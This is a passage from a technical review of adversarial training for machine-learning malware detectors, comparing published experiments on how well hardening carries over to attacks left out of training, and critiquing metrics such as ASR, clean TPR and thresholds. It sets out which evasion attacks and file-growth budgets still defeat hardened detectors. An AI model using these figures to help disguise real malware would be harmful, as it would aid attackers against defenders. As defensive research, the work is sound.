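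Some attacks can't run against some detectors. EXE-scanner consists of decision trees, which have no usable gradients, so Kozak and colleagues reran only the seven attacks that don't need them. This excluded all three attacks on the DOS header. For two of those, they had found no feature that EXE-scanner could use to detect the change. An attacker could search for similar header changes using only the detector's outputs, so a test needs a substitute for these attacks before it can show that the detector is robust to them.

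A low ASR can also mean that the attack software isn't working properly. When Li and colleagues got a surprisingly low ASR on their unhardened detector, they ran the same software against MalConv. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, in line with the published result, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the low ASR.

An altered program counts as a successful attack only if it evades the detector and still works. If 60 out of 100 altered programs evade the detector but 15 of those 60 no longer work, the attack success rate (ASR) is 45%. The tester can find the broken ones by running the original and altered versions in a sealed environment and comparing what they do. This is worth doing even for changes designed not to break the program. Kozak and colleagues report that AMG's developers rebuilt the changes from an earlier tool and found in such tests that their versions preserved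 behaviour better than the earlier ones.

### ASR and clean TPR

Two hypothetical detectors, P and Q, have the same false positive rate. The tester gives both the same 1,000 malicious files, then attacks the files that each one catches.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught before alteration | 900 | 500 |
| Malware lost to the attack | 90 | 25 |
| ASR | 10% | 5% |
| Malware still caught | 810 | 475 |
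| Lost among the 500 files that both catch | 20 | 25 |
| ASR on those 500 files | 4% | 5% |

Detector Q has half the attack success rate (ASR) of detector P, yet Q would miss 525 malicious files, compared with 190 for P. Q's ASR is low partly because Q detects so few malicious files before the attack. If the files it detects are the most obvious malware, they are probably also the hardest to disguise.

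The last two rows add the assumption that P catches all 500 files that Q catches when there is no attack. The attack makes P miss 20 of those files and Q miss 25, so P is slightly more robust on them. The other 70 files that the attack makes P miss are ones that Q missed even without an attack.

Li and colleagues use this control when they compare nine detectors. For each test month and FPR, they attack only the common malware set, the files that all nine detectors catch before alteration, so every detector's ASR has the same denominator.

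A drawback of the common set is that the weakest detector largely determines which files are in it, and one of the nine detectors caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware on average. The set therefore contains the malware that is easiest to detect, and an attack may do better on the rest. In the example, 17.5% of the 400 files that only P catches evade it after the attack. The set can also become very small. Li and colleagues' sets contained between 54 and 541 files, and with 54, a single evasion changes the ASR by almost two percentage points.

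The tester therefore has to report the clean TPR alongside the ASR, even when using a common set. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the clean TPR because it depends on the ratio of harmless to malicious files. One of Kozak and colleagues' detectors had an accuracy of 72.8% on their full test set, and 94.0% after they randomly removed malware until there were ten harmless files for every malicious one. It caught only about a third of the malware both times.

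### A separate threshold for each detector

Comparing P and Q would mean little if P flagged ten times as many harmless files as Q does. This can easily happen after hardening, because training a detector to flag harmless-looking malware may also raise the scores of harmless files. If the threshold isn't changed, the detector then catches more altered malware partly because it flags more files of every kind.

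*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) reports that MalConv, after fine-tuning on synthetic malware data, caught 1,886 of 1,961 altered files (96%). But its false positive rate also rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on which group of malware the training targeted. It's unclear how many of the altered files it would catch at the original false positive rate. The attacks had also targeted the original MalConv, so the test replayed existing files instead of running new attacks against the fine-tuned model.

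The remedy is to recalibrate by choosing a new threshold for each detector so that all have the same FPR. Li and colleagues do this at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, using one shared set of harmless files. Ideally, these files appear in neither the training set nor the final test. Kozak and colleagues also set a threshold for each detector, but use the harmless files from their test set.

Reporting detection rates at several FPRs helps, because the detectors' ranking can change with the FPR. At an FPR of 1%, Kozak and colleagues' retrained detector caught 98.2% of altered malware, and their original detector with EXE-scanner added caught 97.3%. At 0.01%, they caught 32.3% and 71.1%, respectively. However, the comparison at 0.01% depends on very few files. The test set had 24,202 harmless files, so this FPR allows about two false alarms, and one unusual file could shift the threshold considerably.

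When testing on newer malware, the tester may leave the threshold unchanged to show what would happen to a user who never updates the detector. Kozak and colleagues did this, and thresholds set for an FPR of 1% on older files gave about 3.5% on newer ones. Recalibrating the threshold would instead show how well the detector can still separate malware from benign files. The tester should report which of these the test measured.

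### The share of attack success removed

Attacks start from different levels of success, which makes it hard to compare how much protection a detector gained against each. A simple measure is the share of attack success that training removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

The two values are the ASRs of the same attack against the detector before and after hardening. Suppose training on one attack lowers its ASR from 80% to 20%, and the ASR of a second attack, left out of training, falls from 40% to 30%. Training removes 75% of the first attack's success and 25% of the second's, so by this measure a third of the protection carries over to the second.

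A negative value means that training helped the attack, as it did in some of Grosse and colleagues' early experiments.

The measure doesn't show how dangerous an attack remains, because a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 2% to 1% both count as 50%. It's also unreliable when the attack rarely worked to begin with. Kozak and colleagues calculate it for EXE-scanner from the percentage of altered files that got through. For one attack, this percentage fell from 0.86% to 0.78%, which they report as a decrease of 9.09%. Those figures fit a change from eleven files to ten. The tester should therefore report both ASRs along with the share removed, and measure both on the same malware.

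### Testing on the attacks used in training

The most common fault in these tests is using the same attacks to make both the training files and the test files. Adding EXE-scanner to Kozak and colleagues' detector raised the share of altered malware it caught from 91% to over 97%, but Rullo criticises this evaluation because the same attacks had produced the training data. It therefore remains unclear how well EXE-scanner would work against other attacks.

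Kozak and colleagues tested EXE-scanner on malware they had kept out of training, but the same eleven attacks appear in both the training and test sets. They conclude that EXE-scanner can "generalize across EXEmples from different generators", where EXEmples are altered programs and generators are the attacks that make them. One model does work against all eleven attacks, but the test doesn't show whether it would work against an attack it had not been trained on.

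EXE-scanner may also have trouble with other attacks. Kozak and colleagues examined which features it relied on and found traces of particular tools, mainly the number of sections for GAMMA and the file size for MAB-Malware. These traces were especially useful because every malicious file in the training data had been altered by an attack, while none of the harmless files had. The researchers warn that relying on file size could cause false alarms on large harmless programs.

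Kozak and colleagues also reran seven of the attacks against detectors with EXE-scanner added, which Rullo doesn't mention. The reruns used a subset of 500 malicious programs. The table compares four of them with the earlier test on replayed files. Each percentage is the share of all altered files that got past the detector. These include versions of malware that the detector would have missed anyway, so the percentages are not quite ASRs.

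| Attack and original target | Replayed files that got through, without and with EXE-scanner | Share removed | Rerun files that got through, without and with EXE-scanner | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA, MalConv | 36.0%, 4.3% | 88% | 40.8%, 0.9% | 98% |
| AMG (learned), decision trees | 54.6%, 6.0% | 89% | 51.6%, 13.1% | 75% |
| MAB-Malware, decision trees | 73.7%, 23.5% | 68% | 70.6%, 61.3% | 13% |
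| MAB-Malware, MalConv | 90.7%, 10.1% | 89% | 89.6%, 82.1% | 8% |

EXE-scanner performed well against GAMMA and fairly well against AMG. It lost most of its protection against MAB-Malware once the attack could respond to it, even though its training data included that tool's output. Tests on replayed files did not reveal this loss. Because all seven attacks had contributed to the training data, the reruns don't address Rullo's criticism either.

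Rullo extends the criticism to earlier work, including that of Lucas and colleagues. This is too broad, since Lucas and colleagues did test some of their detectors on attacks left out of training.

Kozak and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Rullo, whose paper came out in October 2026. They had already conceded the main point in their 2025 revision, where they listed the limited selection of attacks as a weakness and described robustness to others as "untested". They also released their code and altered files, so other researchers could test this. For example, they could train EXE-scanner on only the four attacks that add no sections, then run the other seven against it.

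## Testing with a family of changes left out of training

The most complete test of this kind for detectors that read raw bytes is from 2023, when Lucas and colleagues trained copies of MalConv on one transformation family each, then attacked each copy with that family and two others. Later work has added to their results and in one case conflicts with them, but no one seems to have repeated the whole comparison.

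### The detectors and the attacks

The programs came from VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows programs first seen in 2020. A program counts as malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. The collection excludes programs flagged by 1 to 39 products, which probably makes the task easier than in practice. About 80% of the programs were used for training.

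Every hardened detector started as the same trained MalConv and then went through up to 55,000 further batches, each with four altered programs and four unaltered ones. The altered programs came from one of three white-box attacks:

- **IPR** replaces instructions with equivalents and can't add any bytes.
- **Disp** relocates code and selects the inert instructions that fill the gap so that they mislead the detector.
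- **Kreuk**, named after the lead author of the paper that introduced it, appends misleading bytes.

In the tests, Disp and Kreuk could enlarge a file by 1%, 3% or 5%. Their success rates below are averages over these three budgets unless one is specified.

The researchers tested each detector on the same 100 malicious programs, none from the training set. They set each detector's threshold separately, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and reran every attack against it from the start, with up to 200 passes over each program. They ran each attack five times because the attacks are partly random.

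### How much protection carried over

The table gives attack success rates after the full 55,000 batches. The figures in brackets are the shares of attack success that training removed, calculated from the rounded rates.

| Trained on | Attacked with IPR | Attacked with Disp | Attacked with Kreuk | Clean TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered programs only | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96.1% |
| IPR | 10% (62%) | 81% (10%) | 83% (1%) | 95.4% |
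| Disp | 15% (42%) | 14% (84%) | 65% (23%) | 94.8% |
| Kreuk, 1% budget | 16% (38%) | 66% (27%) | 30% (64%) | 90.1% |

The IPR and Disp rows each show the mean for four detectors, trained on 1, 3, 5 or 10 passes of the attack. The Kreuk row shows the result for a single detector.

Each kind of training worked best against its own attack and gave some, but much less, protection against the others. Training on Disp cut Disp's success rate by 84%, IPR's by 42% and Kreuk's by 23%. An attacker who switched from Disp to Kreuk would still have succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

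These figures are less impressive than the one in the paper's abstract, where Lucas and colleagues report a fall from 90% to 5% for one attack, which they call the best case. That result comes from the detector that did best against Disp after training on ten passes of Disp for all 55,000 batches, so the attack was not left out of training. The best result for IPR against its own attack was 6%, also a little better than the mean.

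Protection also carried over unevenly between families. Training on Disp or Kreuk, the two attacks that insert misleading bytes, gave some protection against all three attacks. Training on Kreuk lowered Disp's success rate by 24 percentage points, and training on Disp lowered Kreuk's by 19, the largest drops between families. Training on IPR, which inserts nothing, gave very little protection against the other two.

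The narrow protection from training on IPR may be due to the attack's weakness rather than to its method of replacing instructions. IPR was by far the weakest attack, fooling the original detector only 26% of the time, and training on examples that a detector already classifies correctly doesn't change it much. Lucas and colleagues similarly suggest that Disp causes larger adjustments because its examples evade the detector more often. The experiment doesn't show whether training on a stronger attack with the same instruction changes would have protected more widely.

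The families also overlap. IPR and Disp both rewrite executable code, while Disp and Kreuk both insert bytes that they optimise, though in different parts of the file. An attack that shared neither property with the training attack would be a harder test. The closest case in the table is training on Kreuk and testing on IPR, where the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 16%. This is some evidence that training can protect against an attack with no obvious common mechanism, but the difference is only ten programs in a hundred.

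The small test set is a limitation. Running each attack five times reduces the noise from the attack, but every run uses the same 100 programs, and a different 100 could easily shift a rate near 15% by several points. The 19-point fall for Kreuk after Disp training is harder to explain as chance than the 1-point change after IPR training, which could be noise.

The researchers chose the 100 programs because the original MalConv flagged them with high confidence, and they report the share that scores below each hardened detector's threshold after the attack. If a hardened detector misses one of these programs even without alteration, that counts as a success for the attack. These rates are therefore not strictly ASRs, and they probably understate the robustness of detectors that lost some clean TPR, such as the one trained on Kreuk.

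The researchers repeated part of the experiment on AvastNet, another neural network that reads raw bytes. All three attacks were more effective against it than against MalConv, perhaps because it reads only 512 KB of a file, so the altered bytes make up a larger share of its input. The pattern was otherwise much the same. Training on IPR or Disp protected best against the attack used in training, and Disp training protected slightly better against Kreuk than IPR training did. The researchers ran out of time to train AvastNet on Kreuk, so they tested whether Kreuk training protects against Disp only on MalConv.

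### Random and guided changes

A detector might learn to handle a family of changes just from training on many examples of it. To check this, Lucas and colleagues also trained detectors on random versions of the attacks, which make the same kinds of changes without choosing the ones that mislead the detector.

Training on random changes hardly worked. Disp still succeeded 78% of the time after training on random relocation, compared with 13% after training on the guided attack for the same number of passes. Training on random appended bytes did no better against Kreuk. Training on random instruction changes left IPR's success rate unchanged at 26%, although that detector trained for less than half as long as the others.

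Training on random changes also gave almost no protection against other families of changes. Against a detector trained on random relocation, IPR succeeded 28% of the time and Kreuk 80%, compared with 26% and 84% against the original detector. The guided Disp attack moves code in the same way, so the wider protection from training on it must come mainly from how it selects its changes.

Protection against the other attacks also depended on how many passes of Disp were used in training. With one pass, IPR's success rate fell to 19%, but Kreuk's only fell to 79%. With ten passes, they fell to 13% and 55%. (These rates are averages over several points in training, so they don't match the table exactly.) Lucas and colleagues suggest that moving code is enough to help against IPR, because Disp and IPR manipulate instructions in similar ways, but that protection against Kreuk comes only once Disp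 has had time to optimise the bytes it inserts. This explanation fits the rates well, but nobody has looked inside the detectors to confirm it.

Going from one pass of IPR to ten lowered Disp's success rate from 88% to 82% but raised Kreuk's from 80% to 89%. Longer training on an attack therefore doesn't always make a detector more robust in general.

Guided versions of Disp and Kreuk took only 12–20% longer to produce than random ones, so a developer has little reason to train on random changes.

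### Training on small budgets

A developer can't know how large a change an attacker will accept. Lucas and colleagues therefore trained some detectors only on files that had grown by 1%, and others on files that had grown by up to 5%, then attacked all of them at every growth limit.

Training at only the 1% budget worked nearly as well against Disp as training at all three budgets. It lowered the attack's average success rate to 20%, compared with 16% for all three. The detector trained at 1% also ended with a slightly higher clean TPR, at 95.5% compared with 95.0%.

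Training on Kreuk with a 1% budget lowered the attack's success rate to 33%, averaged over the course of training. Adding budgets of 3% and 5% cut the detector's true positive rate on unmodified malware from 96% to 17%, and all three attacks, even IPR, then succeeded 94% of the time.

That 94% is a poor measure of evasion. The detector misses 83% of ordinary malware, so it probably misses many of the test programs before anyone alters them, and the researchers' method counts each of those misses as a successful attack. The detector could no longer separate malware from harmless files at such a low false positive rate.

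Lucas and colleagues take the Disp and Kreuk results as a hint that an attacker can't easily defeat this training with larger changes of the same kind. That seems fair for growth of up to 5%, the most they tested. But hardened detectors still do worse as the allowed growth rises, and the averages don't show how much worse. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the separate rates for the most robust detectors from the 2023 experiment.

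| Attack and budget | Original detector | Most robust Disp-trained detector | Detector trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 26% | 13% | 13% |
| Disp, 1% | 78% | 5% | 10% |
| Disp, 3% | 94% | 8% | 12% |
| Disp, 5% | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Kreuk, 1% | 65% | 36% | 9% |
| Kreuk, 3% | 90% | 55% | 21% |
| Kreuk, 5% | 95% | 71% | 33% |
| Clean TPR | 96% | 93% | 91% |

Disp training removed 45% of Kreuk's success at the smallest budget and 25% at the largest. It removed 94% and 89% of Disp's success at the same budgets. Protection against the attack left out of training was therefore weaker, and it faded faster as the attacker added more bytes. A tester who tried the new attack only at a small budget would overestimate the protection.

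These figures are also favourable to the detectors, because the researchers used the results of the same attacks to pick the most robust detector for each kind of training.

### Changes that break the program

If the protection comes from the misleading bytes, a developer might get it without producing working programs. Lucas and colleagues tested this with a method they call Greedy, which finds the bytes anywhere in the file that most influence the detector's verdict and replaces them with misleading values. The changed file usually won't run, so it's no use to an attacker, but the developer can still train the detector on it.

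Training with Greedy on 1% of each file lowered the success rate of IPR from 26% to 22%, of Disp from 90% to 67%, and of Kreuk from 84% to 54%. All three attacks were in effect left out of training, because the detector never saw a file that any of them had produced. Against Disp, this detector did about as well as the one trained on Kreuk.

This supports the researchers' explanation that detectors gain some of the shared protection by learning to rely less on small groups of very influential bytes. That explanation also fits the weaker result against IPR, which can change bytes only where an equivalent instruction exists and can't place the most misleading ones anywhere in the file.

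The method also lowered the clean TPR from 96% to 86%, a larger drop than training with any of the three attacks caused at the budgets in the first table. Lucas and colleagues think this is because the broken files look less like real programs than the attacks' output does. Raising the budget to 3% or 5% weakened the detector further and made the attacks more successful, as it had with Kreuk. GreedyBlock, the same group's 2024 refinement, avoids most of this loss.

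### Training on three attacks and testing on others

The researchers also trained a detector on an equal mixture of IPR, Disp and Kreuk. After 55,000 batches, the success rates were 13% for IPR, 14% for Disp and 21% for Kreuk, with a clean TPR of 91.2%.

The detector trained on the mixture did a little worse against IPR and Disp than the best detectors specialised in those attacks. It did better against Kreuk than specialised training, which had left that attack with a 30% success rate. Because the total number of batches stayed the same, the detector saw fewer examples of each attack than the specialised ones did. It saw only a third as many Kreuk examples, so the extra protection against Kreuk presumably came from training on Disp. Longer training might close the gap on IPR and Disp, but the experiment didn't test this.

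An attacker who could choose among all the attacks and budgets in the second table would do best with Kreuk at 5% against either hardened detector. This would succeed 71% of the time against the detector trained on Disp and 33% against the one trained on all three attacks. The best attack against the original detector would succeed 99% of the time. Covering more families lowered the attacker's highest success rate much more than perfecting the defence against one of them.

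None of those three attacks was new to this detector, however. To test it on unfamiliar changes, Lucas and colleagues used code from MAB-Malware, the tool that later caused trouble for EXE-scanner. MAB-Malware changes a file's headers and sections. For example, it can rename a section, add a new one, append data to one or invalidate the checksum. They used it to attack both the hardened detector and the original, using the same 100 malicious programs.

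The hardened detector caught 49% of the altered programs on average, compared with 23% for the original. Training therefore cut the attack's success rate by about a third, from 77% to 51%. This is a worthwhile improvement against an attack not used in training, but about half of the altered programs still got through.

It is debatable how new these changes were to the detectors. The version of Kreuk in this experiment puts its bytes in a new section at the end of the file, which is close to what MAB-Malware does when it adds a section. Training included nothing similar to renaming a section or breaking the checksum. The researchers report only the average over all the changes, so the improvement could come largely from the familiar ones. They also didn't run this test on the detectors trained on a single attack, so it is unclear whether the mixture of attacks mattered or Kreuk alone was enough.

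Some of the altered programs may also have stopped working. MAB-Malware's developers reported that five of its seven changes occasionally break a program, so the true success rates against both detectors could be lower than these figures.

At most, this part of the experiment supports the claim that training on several families gives partial protection against some others. The best results against IPR and Disp came from specialised training, so Lucas and colleagues suggest that a group of detectors, each trained on a different attack, may be a better system, though they didn't build one.

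### Later work on raw-byte detectors

The amount of computation required may be part of the reason nobody has repeated the comparison. In 2024, Lucas and colleagues estimated that training the detector on all three attacks took about 15 million seconds (174 days) of processor time. Testing a detector took another 17 days on average. *RoMA* (2025), which uses adversarial training on raw bytes for the related task of identifying which group made a piece of malware, also describes the 2023 method's training overhead as considerable.

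Another open question is how far results on MalConv apply to other detectors. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data, then attacked them by rewriting the DOS header, inserting content before the first section and adding sections from harmless programs. They combined the detection rates across attack budgets into a score from 0 to 1. MalConv scored 0.18 and a detector with AvastNet's design scored 0.01, but BBDnn, which also reads raw bytes, scored 0.79.

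None of the 30 detectors was adversarially trained, so the benchmark can't confirm or contradict the 2023 results. Twenty-two of them scored below 0.2, so MalConv's weakness is not unusual. The exceptions were BBDnn, its variants and a detector that uses EMBER features. BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB of a file, which may help because content added after that point can't affect its output. Such a detector would have different weaknesses for adversarial training to remove, and nobody has tested whether removing one would help with the others.

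Rullo came closer to separating attacks in training by fine-tuning MalConv on the output of one attack at a time, but he then tested it on unaltered malware from the same family (a group of related malicious programs). Before fine-tuning, MalConv recognised only 1 of 10 test programs from a family called Vflooder. Fine-tuning on five examples from an attack that extends the file header raised this to 10, while 49 examples from an attack that inserts content before a section raised it to 4. So the choice of attack mattered more than the number of examples. The test used only ten programs and measured recognition of related malware, so it is weak evidence about evasion. On evasion, Rullo cites Zainab and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped in some cases but didn't consistently protect against diverse attacks.

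The clearest disagreement comes from Li and colleagues, whose detector turns each file into an image. They trained some versions on MalGuise, an attack that reroutes function calls in real programs, and others on PGD, which slightly shifts every pixel of the image, even if the result doesn't correspond to a working program. Training on MalGuise lowered its success rate from 13% to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded 100% of the time against these detectors, as it had against the undefended one. At false positive rates of 1% and 2%, nearly all the detectors trained on PGD did no better against MalGuise than the undefended detector, and some did worse.

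That result is much worse than the partial protection on MalConv, but the two experiments differ in important ways. PGD and MalGuise have less in common than Disp and Kreuk do, and an attacker may not be able to turn PGD's edits into a real file. MalGuise also rarely fooled this detector to begin with, which left little room for improvement. MalConv would be a better test of whether protection carries over to MalGuise, because MalGuise usually fools it.

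The size of the training budget also mattered more in Li and colleagues' tests than it did on MalConv. One of their detectors, trained on small pixel changes, missed 70% of attacks that used changes four times as large, at an FPR of 2%. Training on the larger changes reduced this to 9%. On MalConv, training with 1% growth was almost as good against Disp as training with up to 5%. The results may differ because a larger budget lets Disp add more bytes of the same kind, whereas it lets PGD change every pixel by a larger amount, which gives the detector values further from any in its training data.

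## Training on altered feature vectors, testing on altered programs

Training on files altered with Lucas and colleagues' Greedy method gave MalConv some protection, even though most of those files no longer ran. Instead of altering files, many developers edit the feature vector, the list of numbers that a detector reads, and train on that. They do this mainly for speed, since they don't have to rebuild a program or run it to check that it still works. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that their attack on real Windows programs took one to two minutes per file on average. At that rate, 1,500 files would take 25 to 50 hours.

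Editing vectors also spares the developer from writing software that changes programs without breaking them. However, the edited vectors may not match any working program, or any that an attacker would produce, so the detector may become robust to changes that don't occur in real attacks.

### How FGSM and PGD edit a vector

Two common methods, FGSM and PGD, come from research on images. Both use the gradient of the loss, which shows for each feature whether a slight increase would make the detector's output more wrong or less wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

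$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

It calculates the gradient for a malicious file, keeps only the sign for each feature, and moves every feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

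Here α is the step size, and Π brings any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. PGD starts from a random value within the limit, say 101. If the gradient points towards a brighter pixel every time, the value goes to 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so PGD sets it to 108, and it stays there. Recalculating the gradient at each step helps because the best direction for one pixel can change when the other pixels change.

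Neither method accounts for what the features mean. In the Windows detector that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, one feature counts the functions a program imports, and many others record whether it imports a particular function. The count has to agree with the others, but PGD changes each feature separately. The researchers wrote down rules of this kind, and none of PGD's edited malware vectors satisfied them.

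Limits like ε also tend to be small, because an altered image should look unchanged to a person. Altered malware doesn't have to look unchanged, and Gimenez and colleagues consider small changes an unrealistic model of what malware writers do.

### The same comparison in three domains

Dyrmishi and colleagues call an attack realistic if its output could exist as a real object. In each of three domains, they hardened one copy of a model on an unrealistic attack that takes little compute and another on a realistic attack. They then measured the robust accuracy of both copies against the realistic attack.

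For text, TextFooler is the realistic attack and replaces words with synonyms, while DeepWordBug is the unrealistic one and misspells them. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

The second domain was traffic from botnets, which are networks of infected computers. A realistic attack called FENCE edits features of the traffic but keeps them consistent with each other. For example, when it changes the number of packets, it also changes the number of bytes. PGD edits features without preserving these relationships.

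For Windows malware, the detector was a random forest that used 24,222 features. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters actual files and runs them in a sealed environment to check that they still work. The researchers retrained the forest on altered versions of 1,500 malicious files.

| Domain and data | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attack | Hardened on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
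| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

PGD gave complete protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text, and practically none for malware. (The researchers give the best botnet result as 99.70% in their discussion, but as 100% for all three datasets in their results table.) The botnet result is most convincing on Neris, where the unhardened detector failed every time. The perfect score on Rbot means less because the detector was poor at separating botnet traffic from ordinary traffic to begin with.

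The malware result isn't just due to impossible vectors. The researchers also tried hardening with MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that can follow rules about the features. All of its edited vectors satisfied the rules, but robust accuracy was 75.8%, slightly lower than with no hardening. Satisfying the known rules doesn't guarantee that a matching program exists or that AIMED would produce it.

Raising the number of edited examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference either. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one malware detector. The detector was a random forest, which has no usable gradients, so the researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network, and the resulting vectors may not have misled the forest much. This can't explain why MoEvA2 failed, because MoEvA2 doesn't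 need gradients.

The training procedure also differed between domains. The botnet detector trained on PGD examples for ten rounds, while the forest was retrained on a fixed collection of examples. Bostani and colleagues distinguish such retraining from full adversarial training, in which the attack generates new examples as the model changes. They dispute earlier findings that extra examples don't help, because full adversarial training on Android benefited from them.

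### Direction and size

To explain the three outcomes, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

If *u* and *v* are the changes that two attacks make to the same example, a cosine similarity of 1 means that they raise and lower the same features in the same proportions, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. The second measure, aggressiveness, is how far an attack moves an example. A comparison needs both measures because two attacks can have a cosine similarity of 1 even if one moves the example a hundred times as far as the other.

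| Data | Attacks compared | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic and realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.89 | 0.90, 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.92 | 0.78, 0.80 |
| Neris | PGD, FENCE | 0.88 | 0.12, 0.49 |
| Rbot | PGD, FENCE | 0.97 | 0.06, 0.09 |
| Virut | PGD, FENCE | 0.90 | 0.13, 0.54 |
| Windows malware | PGD, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02, 42.26 |

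For malware, PGD's changes point about 67 degrees away from AIMED's and are about two thousand times smaller. The forest therefore learns little from training on them about the region of feature space where AIMED's files end up.

The size comparison for malware needs some caution because the published table appears to have two standard deviations swapped. It lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED's aggressiveness and 629.34 for MoEvA2's, whose mean is 0.02. If they are swapped, a few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's average, and a typical file may have changed much less than that average.

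The two measures also don't explain why hardening worked better for botnet traffic than for text. The two text attacks are almost equal in size and similar in direction, but hardening gave only partial protection. On Neris, hardening gave complete protection even though PGD's changes are a quarter the size of FENCE's. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat that difference in size as small because it is only 0.37, but the ratio seems at least as relevant.

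Both botnet attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature, so training on PGD dealt with the feature that FENCE depended on most. In the text experiments, the synonym examples were spread more widely through the model's internal representation than the misspelled ones, by 72% for positive film reviews but only 6% for inoffensive tweets. Misspellings move a sentence in roughly the same direction as synonyms, but they therefore miss some of the places that synonyms can reach.

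The malware attacks had much less in common. PGD changed nearly every feature slightly, while MoEvA2 changed only those that describe how often each byte occurs. AIMED changed byte frequencies and also many features that record imported functions. It altered 266 features in every file but never changed those for imported libraries, because none of its transformations adds a library. This agrees with what Bostani and colleagues found on Android, where training against one attack protected against another when both altered the same features.

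### Pixel changes and rerouted function calls

Li and colleagues tested both directions, from edited inputs to altered programs and from altered programs to edited inputs. Their image-based detector uses a neural network originally trained on photographs. Each monthly update combines the newly labelled files with a fixed set from earlier in 2024. The update also trains the network to represent old and new files similarly, so that the network can keep using what it learned from the old ones.

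They hardened this detector with either PGD, limited to 2/255 or 8/255 of the brightness scale, or MalGuise's rerouted function calls. Some versions were trained only on altered new files, while others were also trained on altered old files. The table gives averages over five monthly tests and three false positive rates. Every attack success rate (ASR) is measured on malware that all nine detectors caught before it was altered.

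| Changes used in training | Files altered | ASR of PGD at 8/255 | ASR of MalGuise | Clean TPR | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, 2/255 | New | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD, 2/255 | Old and new | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, 8/255 | New | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD, 8/255 | Old and new | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
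| MalGuise | New | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise | Old and new | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The table omits two detectors whose training used a different rule for choosing changes to old files. MalGuise succeeded against them 11.6% and 14.8% of the time, which fits the same pattern.

PGD had a 100% success rate against the detectors trained on MalGuise, but this overstates the practical threat. PGD changes the whole image, including the parts that come from the program's instructions, and a file altered to match would almost certainly not run. The result does show that training on MalGuise left the network just as sensitive to small changes spread across its input.

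The other direction matters more to a developer who hopes to save time by training on altered feature vectors. After PGD training, MalGuise's success rate was between 10.2% and 15.0%, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector. Even the lowest figure varied by about 7 percentage points between months, so it isn't good evidence of an improvement. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of protection to PGD making small changes everywhere, while MalGuise makes changes in a few places. They didn't calculate cosine similarity, but the contrast resembles the one between PGD and AIMED.

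MalGuise was weak from the outset, which also makes any improvement in the detector hard to see. In the smallest test set, of 54 files, a 13% success rate would mean only seven successful attacks. Li and colleagues think the network's early training on photographs taught it to recognise broad patterns and pay little attention to small local changes, which would also leave MalGuise with little information to guide its search. They didn't test this explanation separately.

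As the table shows, PGD training at 2/255 gave little protection even against PGD itself at 8/255. Li and colleagues call this "robustness overfitting", which differs from the robust overfitting that image researchers describe. Training on the larger changes lowered clean TPR from 66.6% to 57.5% for detectors trained on both old and new files.

Altering the old files was essential for PGD training but hardly worthwhile for MalGuise. It lowered MalGuise's success rate by only another two percentage points, while cutting clean TPR by more than half and making each update take 24 times as long.

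### Retraining on Android apps

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) compare the two kinds of training more directly, using Android apps. They retrained each detector on either edited feature vectors or apps that had actually been altered, starting from 40 malicious apps in both cases, and tested it on 100 others.

They edited vectors in two ways. Salt and Pepper sets randomly chosen features to their lowest or highest values until the detector makes a mistake. Coordinate Greedy instead searches for changes that minimize

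$$Q(x') = f(x') + \lambda\, c(x',x)$$

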